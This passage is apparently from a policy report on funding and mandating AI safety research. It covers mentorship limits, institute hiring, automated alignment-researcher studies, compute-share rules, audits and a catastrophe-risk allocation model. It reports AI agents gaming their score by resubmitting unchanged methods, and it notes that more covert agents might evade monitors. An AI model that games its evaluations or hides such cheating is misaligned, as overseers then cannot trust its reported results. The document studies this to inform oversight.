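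The limit is somewhat less strict than this ratio suggests, because a mentor can teach in more than one programme a year and other fellowships may give each mentor more students. Mentoring can also take little time. If 100 mentors each gave one day a week for 12 weeks, they would spend 1,200 days in total, or roughly five working years. Their 120 fellows would contribute about 28 years of work, some of which would advance the mentors' own research.

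Fellows also need research judgement, which is the ability to choose a worthwhile question, notice when an experiment can't answer it, and abandon an approach that isn't working. People usually learn this by making mistakes on their own projects and having someone explain what went wrong. A larger budget can give more people that chance, but they still can't get several projects' worth of experience in three months.

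A government could pay employers for the hours their senior researchers spend mentoring, or for assistants to handle administration and routine code review. It could also admit a third more fellows than mentors can comfortably supervise and see whether the quality of the fellows' research falls. Setting a target only for the number of graduates would probably be the worst option, because programmes could meet it by reducing supervision.

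### How AISI and CAISI recruit

CAISI has to compete with some of the world's highest-paying employers on a budget of $10 million. At $300,000 per person, it could employ 33 people if it spent nothing on equipment. If higher pay raised the cost to $450,000 per person, it could employ only 22.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing and evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty", and said this would require resources.

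A tour of duty is a fixed period in government, after which the recruit returns to a company or university. Recruits can accept lower pay more easily for two years than for a whole career, and they bring recent experience of how companies build models. But an institute with 40 posts and two-year tours would need to replace 20 people every year. If each new recruit needed six months to learn the work and get access to sensitive systems, a quarter of the institute's staff time would go to getting started.

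Tours also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to return to OpenAI next year may be reluctant to publish a damaging report about its models. The government could bar evaluators from assessing their former employers and restrict which companies they join right after they leave, but each restriction would make the job less attractive. A core of permanent staff would help preserve knowledge between tours.

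AISI's larger, multi-year budget lets it plan longer appointments. Its researchers also mentor MATS fellows and publish with academics, so they can observe candidates' work before hiring them, and candidates know they can remain part of the research community if they join. AISI's access to unreleased models may attract people who would reject an ordinary government job at the same salary.

Neither institute can remove every delay with money. Work on classified material requires a security clearance, which can take months and may exclude foreign researchers. A government can reduce the problem by keeping most alignment and interpretability research unclassified, requiring clearance only for subjects such as weapons or state hacking, and letting recruits start on unclassified work while they wait.

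Civil-service pay scales can also stop an institute from matching a salary offer even when it has the money. If the top grade pays $200,000 and the candidate has an offer of $500,000, doubling the institute's budget doesn't help unless the law allows an exception. The institute could instead fund the researcher's position at a university or non-profit, but it would have less control over the work.

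### Automated researchers on measurable problems

AI systems may be able to do some of the work that governments can't find people to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen took part through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in smaller language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours.

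Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each of three to five tests:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

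A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, with 1 as a perfect score, has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The program disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations, which the agents hadn't used to choose their methods.

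Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The contest was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result for a given failure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct comparison. The human participants also may not represent the strongest researchers at AI companies.

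In 60 further runs, agents did about equally well in the half that began with a human researcher's idea and the half in which they chose their own direction. But all the agents had read earlier human research. Removing the initial literature review in one run reduced the fraction closed from 29.4 percent to 20.7 percent, though a single run is weak evidence.

Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus another $960 for 240 chip-hours at an assumed $4 each. By comparison, one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200 and produce a single untested idea. These figures exclude the cost of the people who designed the tests and built the system.

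In another experiment, a different Claude model, Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on a behavioural test of the ten failures, close to the 72 percent scored by the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to choose its data, so the score may overstate how well the trained model would behave elsewhere.

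Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None became a reported result. An agent that tried harder to hide its actions might be more difficult to catch.

### Automated researchers on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One, by a team that included AISI researchers, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model for analysing tables was built to handle.

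Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus credits for chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would conference submissions. They rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except when the organisers had to fix one software fault. The researchers also found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own.

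The agents then tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent. Automated reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

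Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the finding could soon be out of date.

Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the difference probably lies mainly in the tasks. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt and could tell when they were improving, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

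In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about research that looks convincing but contains errors neither people nor other AI agents notice. Poor research that reviewers reject is fairly safe by comparison. Errors could go unnoticed even if the AI system isn't trying to sabotage the work and a solution exists. A developer might then train a more powerful model in the false belief that it had made the model safe.

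### Choosing between people and compute

For problems with good tests, compute is already a useful substitute for some researchers' time. At $8 an hour for an agent and its chip, $1 million buys 125,000 hours. The same money would employ about three people for a year. Agents working at the rate of Chen's would produce roughly 78,000 training methods in those hours. A person who spent half an hour on each method would need more than 20 years to read them.

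When a reliable test can rank proposed methods, a researcher can read the ten highest-scoring ones and check them carefully. Without such a test, the researcher can't tell which ten to read, and extra compute mostly produces more methods to sort through. People and compute are therefore still fairly poor substitutes for each other in open-ended research, but they have become better substitutes in work on measurable failures.

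A government with little time should probably first fund a few experienced researchers who can write good tests, and enough chips and model use for agents to work on those tests. It should be slower to replace people with agents on questions where only an expert can recognise a good answer. If agents repeatedly pass evaluations like Kirgis's under independent review, more of the budget can shift to compute.

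AI agents are best at running experiments and fixing code, the tasks beginners have traditionally done while learning to choose better research questions. An employer that gives all this work to agents will save money now but may have nobody ready to supervise the agents in five years. A fellowship may therefore need to pay people to do some projects that an agent could finish sooner, and judge those projects partly by what the fellow learned.

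## Requiring companies to do safety research, and checking that they do

A public institute can't hire most of the experienced people in AI or buy most of the chips, because AI companies already have them. A government could instead require companies to use some of their staff and chips for safety research. Such a requirement is fairly easy to write, but it is harder to check that a company has added safety research and not just relabeled existing work.

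### Four designs

The best-known proposal is a minimum share of R&D spending for safety. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. That category is broader than AI safety research, since work on privacy or fairness would presumably count.

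A required share of spending covers salaries and outside grants as well as chips, but the company sets the prices it charges its own teams. If it charges its safety team $4 for a chip-hour that costs $2 to provide, its reported spending on safety compute doubles and the team gets no extra chips.

A minimum safety compute share avoids this problem by counting chip-hours. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from a forecasting group, suggests that the government require AI companies to use some percentage of their compute for outside customers and some for safety research, ideally research they make public, and let them use the rest for capability research. But a compute share doesn't require companies to hire safety researchers. A company could comply by giving a team of 20 people more chips than they can use, and it would get no credit for hiring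 a mathematician who needs hardly any.

With a levy, the government takes money from companies and pays other people to do the research. Britain has charged gambling companies such a levy since April 2025, and a fifth of the proceeds fund gambling research through UKRI. Before that, companies chose how much to donate. An AI levy could support researchers who don't depend on the company whose models they study, but the researchers would still need access to those models. The government could collect part of the levy in chip-hours or model access, which outside groups often find harder to get than cash.

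The fourth design attaches a condition to something a company wants, such as a permit, contract or subsidy. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed a version in 2026 in which the government would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move resources from that work to making research automation safer, or to spreading AI to more users. A company that chose the second option could satisfy the policy without funding any safety research.

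To compare the four, suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on R&D, $7 billion of it on compute. It spends 6 percent of its compute budget and 6 percent of the rest on safety, or $600 million in total. The rates in the table are illustrative, apart from the one-third share.

| Requirement | Extra safety research if the company complies fully | How the company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| At least a third of R&D spending | $2.73 billion | Call product work safety research |
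| At least 10 percent of research compute | $280 million | Run large experiments of little value |
| A levy of 1 percent of R&D spending | $100 million, done by outsiders | Cut its own safety work by the same amount |
| The 10 percent compute share as a condition of a government contract | $280 million | Turn down the contract |

In the last row, the company wouldn't move $280 million of compute for a contract that earns it $50 million in profit. It might do so if its permit to run a data centre required it, because it would have much more to lose.

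A company can also reduce what either minimum share requires of it by shrinking the total from which the government calculates the percentage. It might rent chips through an affiliate or record capability research as customer service. A rule therefore has to cover affiliates and rented chips, and define R&D the same way for every company.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's 2023 pledge shows how much the wording of a minimum share matters. When the company set up its Superalignment team, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to this.

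The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

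These readings lead to very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and its total doubled every year afterwards. The last row shows a stronger promise that OpenAI didn't make, but a casual reader might have thought it did.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
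| 5 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |
| 20 percent of each year's total | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but later said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just that team's work. Outsiders can't check this either, because OpenAI hasn't published a count of the eligible work.

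Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike's public account fits theirs. Some sources thought Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A team with a legal claim to the compute wouldn't have needed that influence.

A binding version could require each company to use a stated percentage of its chip-hours each quarter for eligible projects. It would also have to specify who counts the hours and what happens if a company falls short. For example, the company might have to give the missing hours to outside researchers.

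### What the law requires now

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws requires developers to fund safety research.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's only provision for research resources, the plan for the CalCompute public cluster, places no duty on companies.

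New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company may have to do some research to meet these duties, such as inventing a test for a danger nobody has measured before, but it can also comply by running existing tests.

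Anyone assessing another bill, such as Illinois's SB 315, should look for a clause that commits a company's money, staff or compute to research. A duty to hire an outside auditor isn't enough, because the auditor checks what the company already does, and the fee may come out of the safety team's budget.

Companies have made broader promises voluntarily. By December 2025, twelve had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. They mainly cover what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, rather than how much research it will fund beforehand.

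The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also voluntary. Six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't specify an amount of compute for safety research. If Congress later did, the accord's auditors could be useful because they would already know the companies' systems.

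### What the Defense Production Act could compel

An administration that didn't want to wait for Congress might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act lets the executive control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the act might even let the government take so much compute that companies couldn't train frontier models on their own. She adds that people dispute whether such measures are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

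Information is probably the easiest thing to compel. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could require companies to report how they divide their compute.

The government could also place a priority order for chip-hours with a cloud company and give the hours to safety researchers. The company would have to fill that order before other customers' orders. This would redirect chips to safety researchers, but the government would still pay for the hours.

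Ordering the research itself would be harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally refuse a priority order for a service it doesn't perform, and a company that sells access to a chatbot doesn't usually sell alignment research. The department can override a refusal, but the company would still be paid for a particular piece of work. Such an order seems unlikely to support a permanent rule that a company spend 10 percent of its own compute on research at its own expense. The government also can't use such an order to stop researchers from resigning.

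Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. A government that wants a lasting minimum share would almost certainly need a new statute.

### India's two percent rule

Since 2014, India has required companies above certain thresholds for profit, turnover or net worth to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, it has had to transfer most of the unspent money to a public fund or a special account, or pay a penalty.

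Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared companies on either side of the thresholds. The rule raised spending overall among the companies it covered, mainly because those that had spent less than 2 percent began spending more. But large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent cut their spending.

A minimum safety share could have the same effect. Imagine three AI companies of equal size that use 2, 3 and 10 percent of their compute for safety, an average of 5 percent. A 5 percent minimum raises the average to 6.7 percent if the third company changes nothing, but leaves it at 5 percent if that company cuts its share to the minimum. The rule could reduce this risk by also forbidding companies to fall far below their previous shares, although a company that expected this might keep its share low beforehand.

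Profit wouldn't suit AI as the base for calculating what companies owe. A developer losing billions of dollars while it builds data centres would owe nothing, even if it had the largest capability programme in the world. R&D spending or compute tracks capability work more closely.

Some details of India's rules would transfer better. The rules exclude a company's normal business activities, so a manufacturer can't count the cost of improving its own product. They cap administrative overheads at 5 percent. Companies can also count contributions to certain public universities and research bodies, so those without a suitable project of their own have a simple way to comply.

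Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, estimated that the obligation lowered the share prices of affected companies by 4.1 percent on average. This is much more than one would expect from a charge of 2 percent of profit, so investors may have feared other costs, or the estimate may reflect other news. Either way, AI companies would have a reason to lobby hard over the definition of eligible work.

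### Relabelled R&D in China

The best evidence on relabelling comes from a Chinese tax break. Companies with "high and new technology" status paid corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25 percent. One condition was that R&D had to exceed 6 percent of sales for the smallest companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for the largest.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021) studied the companies' tax records. Many companies reported R&D spending just above their threshold, and far fewer than expected reported spending just below it. This alone doesn't show whether they did more research, because a company could have hired engineers or relabeled other expenses as R&D.

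To distinguish real R&D from relabelled expenses, the economists looked at other administrative expenses, which Chinese accounts list next to R&D. These expenses fell abruptly at the threshold, which suggests that companies had moved some of them into the R&D column. The study then used a model of companies' choices to estimate that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 percent of reported R&D. The model also implies that doubling real R&D would raise a company's productivity by 9 percent.

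At the same rate of mislabeling, $1 billion of reported safety research would contain $758 million of real work. The rate for AI could be higher, because safety research is much harder to distinguish from capability research than research expenses are from office expenses. It could also be lower, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and auditors could spend months on each. China's tax authorities could not do that for thousands of manufacturers.

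When a company's safety spending rises, an auditor can check whether related budgets fell. If safety spending rises by $200 million in the same quarter that "model quality" spending falls by $190 million, and no staff have changed roles or projects, the company has probably relabelled existing work as safety research.

The same study found that a tax break with a threshold worked better than an ordinary R&D tax credit when relabelling was common. With a credit, every relabelled yuan presumably lowers the company's tax, whereas a threshold attracts only companies willing to do enough to reach it. Companies just below the threshold are still tempted to relabel, so auditors should look at them first.

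### Work that serves both purposes

Some projects don't fit either label, even when everyone is honest. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, measured this problem for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The researchers gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

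More capable models generally did better on a popular test of truthfulness and on tests of which answers people prefer. Capability had little to do with results on some tests of social bias. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where knowing less counts as safer.

If the government paid companies for higher scores on the truthfulness test, it would therefore reward any company that trained a larger model. It could instead pay for the part of the score that capability doesn't predict. If a model's capability score predicts 80 percent on a safety test and the model gets 83 percent, the government would pay only for the extra three points.

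This correction can discount real improvements. A model that becomes more truthful because it knows more is still more truthful, and its users benefit. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test measures anything important. Ren and colleagues' method is better for finding claims that need an explanation than for deciding which projects deserve funding.

Gan later gave theoretical evidence on why the overlap matters. In his model, a regulator must set the compute shares before it knows how safety research works. He tries 13 possibilities, including three in which safety compute also advances capability, and measures how much the chance of catastrophe exceeds what a fully informed regulator could achieve. In the ten cases without overlap, the excess is at most 0.28 percentage points.

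In one of his main cases, the worst excess with overlap is 5.9 points. Learning in advance whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that excess, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The overlap matters more than productivity because it changes how much a given rule slows development, and so how much safety compute the regulator can justify requiring. These numbers depend on an assumed scenario, but they give some reason to think a regulator should spend more effort on classifying the work than on predicting its results.

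The simplest way to handle the overlap is for companies to report two figures. The first would cover work the company has little commercial reason to do, such as deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether a monitor catches it. The second would cover shared work, such as human-feedback training. A company might report 4 percent of its compute under the first figure and another 9 percent under the second. If the legal minimum applied only to the first, the company would have less to gain from arguing about the shared work. It would probably keep doing that work because customers pay for it.

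### How an audit could work

The process starts by defining eligible work, with examples and exclusions. The definition could exclude routine monitoring of deployed models and any project judged mainly by whether it improves a product. Before each large project, the company would file a short statement of the research question, the harm it concerns and the result that would change what the company does. Auditors could then compare the statement with the finished work, and the company would find it harder to invent a safety purpose afterwards.

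The company would then log its compute by project, as Dean and Larsen propose. Each entry would list the number of chips, the hours, the team, the model and the filed statement. Anthropic doesn't yet keep such a log. According to Gan, it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and the July 2026 estimate of 6 percent for safety relied on best-effort labels for one week.

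Auditors can check the total without judging anyone's motives. A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If its log accounts for only 15.9 million, the missing 5 percent is almost as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. The auditor then needs to find out whether those chips were idle or running unrecorded jobs. Auditors can also compare the log with electricity use, cloud bills and chip purchases.

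The technology for checking compliance is partly in place. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it possible, now or in the near future, to verify the amount of compute and how much of it goes to training or inference (running a trained model). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips under an agreement between the US and China. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and manufacturers' customer records would lead to the others. The chips would then move to licensed data centres, where each country could monitor the other's work with equipment that would take one or two years to develop. Nobody has tested the 98.5 percent estimate. Auditing one cooperative company's data centres within one country should be much easier.

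An auditor can learn very little about the purpose of compute from how much went to training and inference. Safety researchers train flawed models to study them and run inference to test finished ones. Capability researchers also use both, and AI agents that improve the next model may use compute almost entirely for inference.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose tracing every computation that affected a given output. This is useful for measuring how much compute went into a model, but it would also count the model's training as part of any safety experiment run on it. If training took 100 million chip-hours and the experiment took 1 million, this method would exaggerate the safety work about a hundredfold. A company's safety share should count only the compute it used to run the experiment.

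Auditors have to read code and results and talk to researchers to judge a job's purpose. They can't do this for every job, so they would check a sample. Sampling chip-hours at random works better than sampling projects, because a few large projects may use most of the compute. The auditors would trace each sampled chip-hour to its project and decide whether the safety label is correct.

Suppose auditors sample 30 chip-hours that a company labeled as safety research and reject 3 of the labels. Their best estimate is that 10 percent of the labels are false, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 percent. If they sampled 300 hours and rejected 30, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 14 percent. Two reviewers should label part of the sample independently. If they often disagree, the definition of safety research is too vague to support a penalty.

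The penalty also has to reflect the chance of getting caught. A company that relabels a dollar of existing work saves roughly the dollar it would have spent on new research. If p is the chance that auditors find the false label and F is the penalty per relabelled dollar, relabelling is unprofitable only when

p × F > 1

If auditors examine a tenth of the work and recognise half the false labels they see, p is 0.05 and F has to exceed $20 for each dollar of research avoided. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly matter to a company avoiding $280 million of research. Governments rarely impose fines of 20 times the amount avoided. They would do better to audit more of the work, which is feasible with so few companies, or to revoke a company's permit for deliberate fraud.

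Finally, the auditor would publish each company's safety share, the rate of rejected labels and a list of projects, with sensitive details removed. Companies shouldn't be able to choose lenient auditors, so AISI or CAISI could assign the auditors and a levy could fund them.

### The case for opening the research itself

An audit still relies on a few people who have seen the evidence. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, describes how limited that evidence was when METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI systems at several companies. Every question in METR's questionnaire had to have an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though such a broad question might have revealed problems nobody had thought of.

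The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers and could redact them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss what the organisation had learned. During one exercise inside a company, one employee could not tell even his manager how it was going for three weeks. Once METR could talk to other experts, they raised considerations it had missed.

Planned Obsolescence supports "total research transparency", a central part of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about how governments should respond to superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that companies would publish the activity of their frontier training data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Model parameters and the activity of data centres that serve customers would stay private.

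Checking a safety requirement would then take much less effort. Scientists at universities and rival companies could see which experiments a company ran and say whether those experiments had a serious safety purpose. The rule wouldn't need to cover every method of evasion in advance, because experts could point out new ones. Researchers could also build on each other's results and avoid paying for the same experiment twice.

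Openness would partly restore an earlier norm. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed results on the effects of compute and data in 2022. Both companies had far less AI revenue to protect then, so these examples show that openness is technically possible, but not that companies would accept it today.

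The commercial objection to total transparency is strong. A company that has spent billions of dollars finding a better training method would have to give it to its competitors, and might not look for the next one. Planned Obsolescence concedes that it would nearly wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property and lose the US much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects governments to settle for third-party audits, preferably with auditors who work inside the companies.

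Some people would welcome weaker incentives for capability research. But if only one government required this transparency, it would slow its own companies while foreign ones read their results for free. For this reason, the AI Futures Project makes transparency part of a proposed agreement with China.

Publication could also help people misuse AI. A paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to break them, as well as the engineers who repair them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns of a risk in the AI Futures Project's plan, under which companies would publish new algorithms even when an international consortium considers them too dangerous to use. If the plan's international agreement collapsed, a country could adopt all of these algorithms almost at once, and its AI systems might improve far faster than if nobody had published the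 research.

The disagreement is mostly about capability research. A narrower rule could require companies to publish only the projects they count towards their minimum safety share. This would discourage relabelling in a way that audits can't, because a company that counted a valuable capability project as safety research would have to reveal it to competitors.

Under the narrower rule, companies might still publish dull experiments and keep their best safety results out of the count, or write papers too vague to use. Auditors would need to check that the published methods match the logged experiments. A company could get credit for results too dangerous to publish by giving the full work to AISI or CAISI, whose staff could confirm that it was real research and decide when others may read it.

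## Deciding who gives up compute for safety research

A rule that makes a developer use a larger share of its compute for safety research leaves open where the extra compute comes from. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts that it signs well in advance, so a regulator can't quickly change the total. The extra compute therefore has to come from serving customers or from capability research.

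Gan's preprint, published in November 2026, compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, by how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe for a given loss to customers. Customers lose something either way, because the first reduces their service now and the second delays their access to better models.

### How the model works

The model follows one developer through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer divides its compute so that

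x + s + i = 1

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Capability rises at the rate

pace = φ × √(x × K)

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ is the productivity of capability research, which increases tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. Progress scales with the square root of research compute, so halving that compute slows progress by only 29 percent.

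Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later month less dangerous:

monthly growth of S = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

Half of the learning at the starting split, such as what the developer learns by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already:

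hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

h is state risk, which the developer runs each month it has a dangerous model, and k is step risk, which comes from each advance in capability. Taking six extra months over the same advance adds six months of state risk but no step risk. Knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, and each additional 0.69 of S halves them. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

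The regulator tries to minimize this probability within two limits. First, customers can't lose more than a set amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget. In his main comparisons, the budget is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. Second, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the developer.

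### Moving ten percentage points

Moving ten percentage points of the developer's compute into safety research triples the safety share. The table applies Gan's formulas to both ways of doing this.

| | Starting split | Ten points from research | Ten points from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Customers | 45% | 45% | 35% |
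| Pace of capability research | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Value of customers' compute | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Safety learning per month | 100% | 137% | 137% |
| Length of takeoff period | 18 months | 19.3 months | 18 months |

The 89 percent is the square root of 40/50, and the 88 percent is the square root of 35/45. Gan uses a square root for customers on the assumption that they use their compute for the most valuable tasks first and so lose the least valuable ones. Their loss of 11.8 percent is slightly over the budget. The largest constant safety share they can fund within the budget is 14.8 percent.

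Tripling safety compute increases safety learning by only 37 percent. By the end of the period, the extra knowledge would reduce the hazard by 43 percent if the compute came from customers, and by 51 percent if it came from other research, because the developer would have 1.3 more months to learn. But taking compute from other research would also keep the developer at each dangerous level for longer and make customers wait longer for the final model.

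### The 63.5 percent threshold

How much customers lose from that wait depends on whether they can use the chips that become free after the takeoff period, when capability research stops in the model. If they can use all of the freed chips at once, their share jumps to 95 percent, and they lose a lot with every month of delay. If they can't use any, perhaps because the developer built the data centres for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less.

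Gan compares the two sources at the point where customers have already funded a safety share of 14.8 percent. The next percentage point has these effects, with service losses restated as a share of what customers would have received during the takeoff period:

| Source of the next point | Reduction in total hazard (H) | Services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
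| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Customers are the better source of compute for safety research if they will be able to use all the freed chips, and capability research is the better source if they can't use any. The two are equally good if customers will be able to use 63.5 percent of all compute once the takeoff period ends, a level Gan calls the funding threshold. Above it, customers should give up the compute, and below it, capability research should give up some too.

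A regulator would find this hard to apply because it would have to predict demand for AI in a world where AI already outperforms the best experts.

The threshold also rises with the service budget, because customers have to drop increasingly valuable tasks as they give up more compute. When their share has fallen from 45 to 22 percent, the next point they lose is worth 43 percent more to them than the first. The threshold reaches 95 percent at a service budget of 30.2 percent. Beyond that, taking compute from research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. At a budget of 69.1 percent, the best rule that Gan found leaves a 30 percent probability of catastrophe if only customers give up compute, and 21 percent if research can give up some too.

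### Doing the safety work early

At the main budget of 11.5 percent, the timing of safety work matters more than where its compute comes from. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the developer can change the share at 12 stages, still taking compute only from customers, the probability falls to 51 percent. Letting the developer also take compute from capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

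The 12-stage rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to the original 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early is more useful because it reduces the danger at every later stage, whereas little danger is left to reduce near the end. Customers also lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

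A simpler rule does almost as well. If the safety share is 25.8 percent for the first 30 percent of the capability gain and 5 percent afterwards, the probability is 52.1 percent.

Part of the case for starting early assumes that learning depends on the share of compute, not the number of chips. In the model, total compute grows eightfold over 18 months, so 5 percent at the end is eight times as many chips as 5 percent at the start but produces no more learning. If learning instead rose with the square root of the number of chips, growth in compute would no longer favour early work, though the other reasons for starting early would remain.

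The rule also requires a safety team to use more than six times as much compute almost overnight, so a regulator might need to recruit researchers and plan experiments well before the takeoff period begins.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

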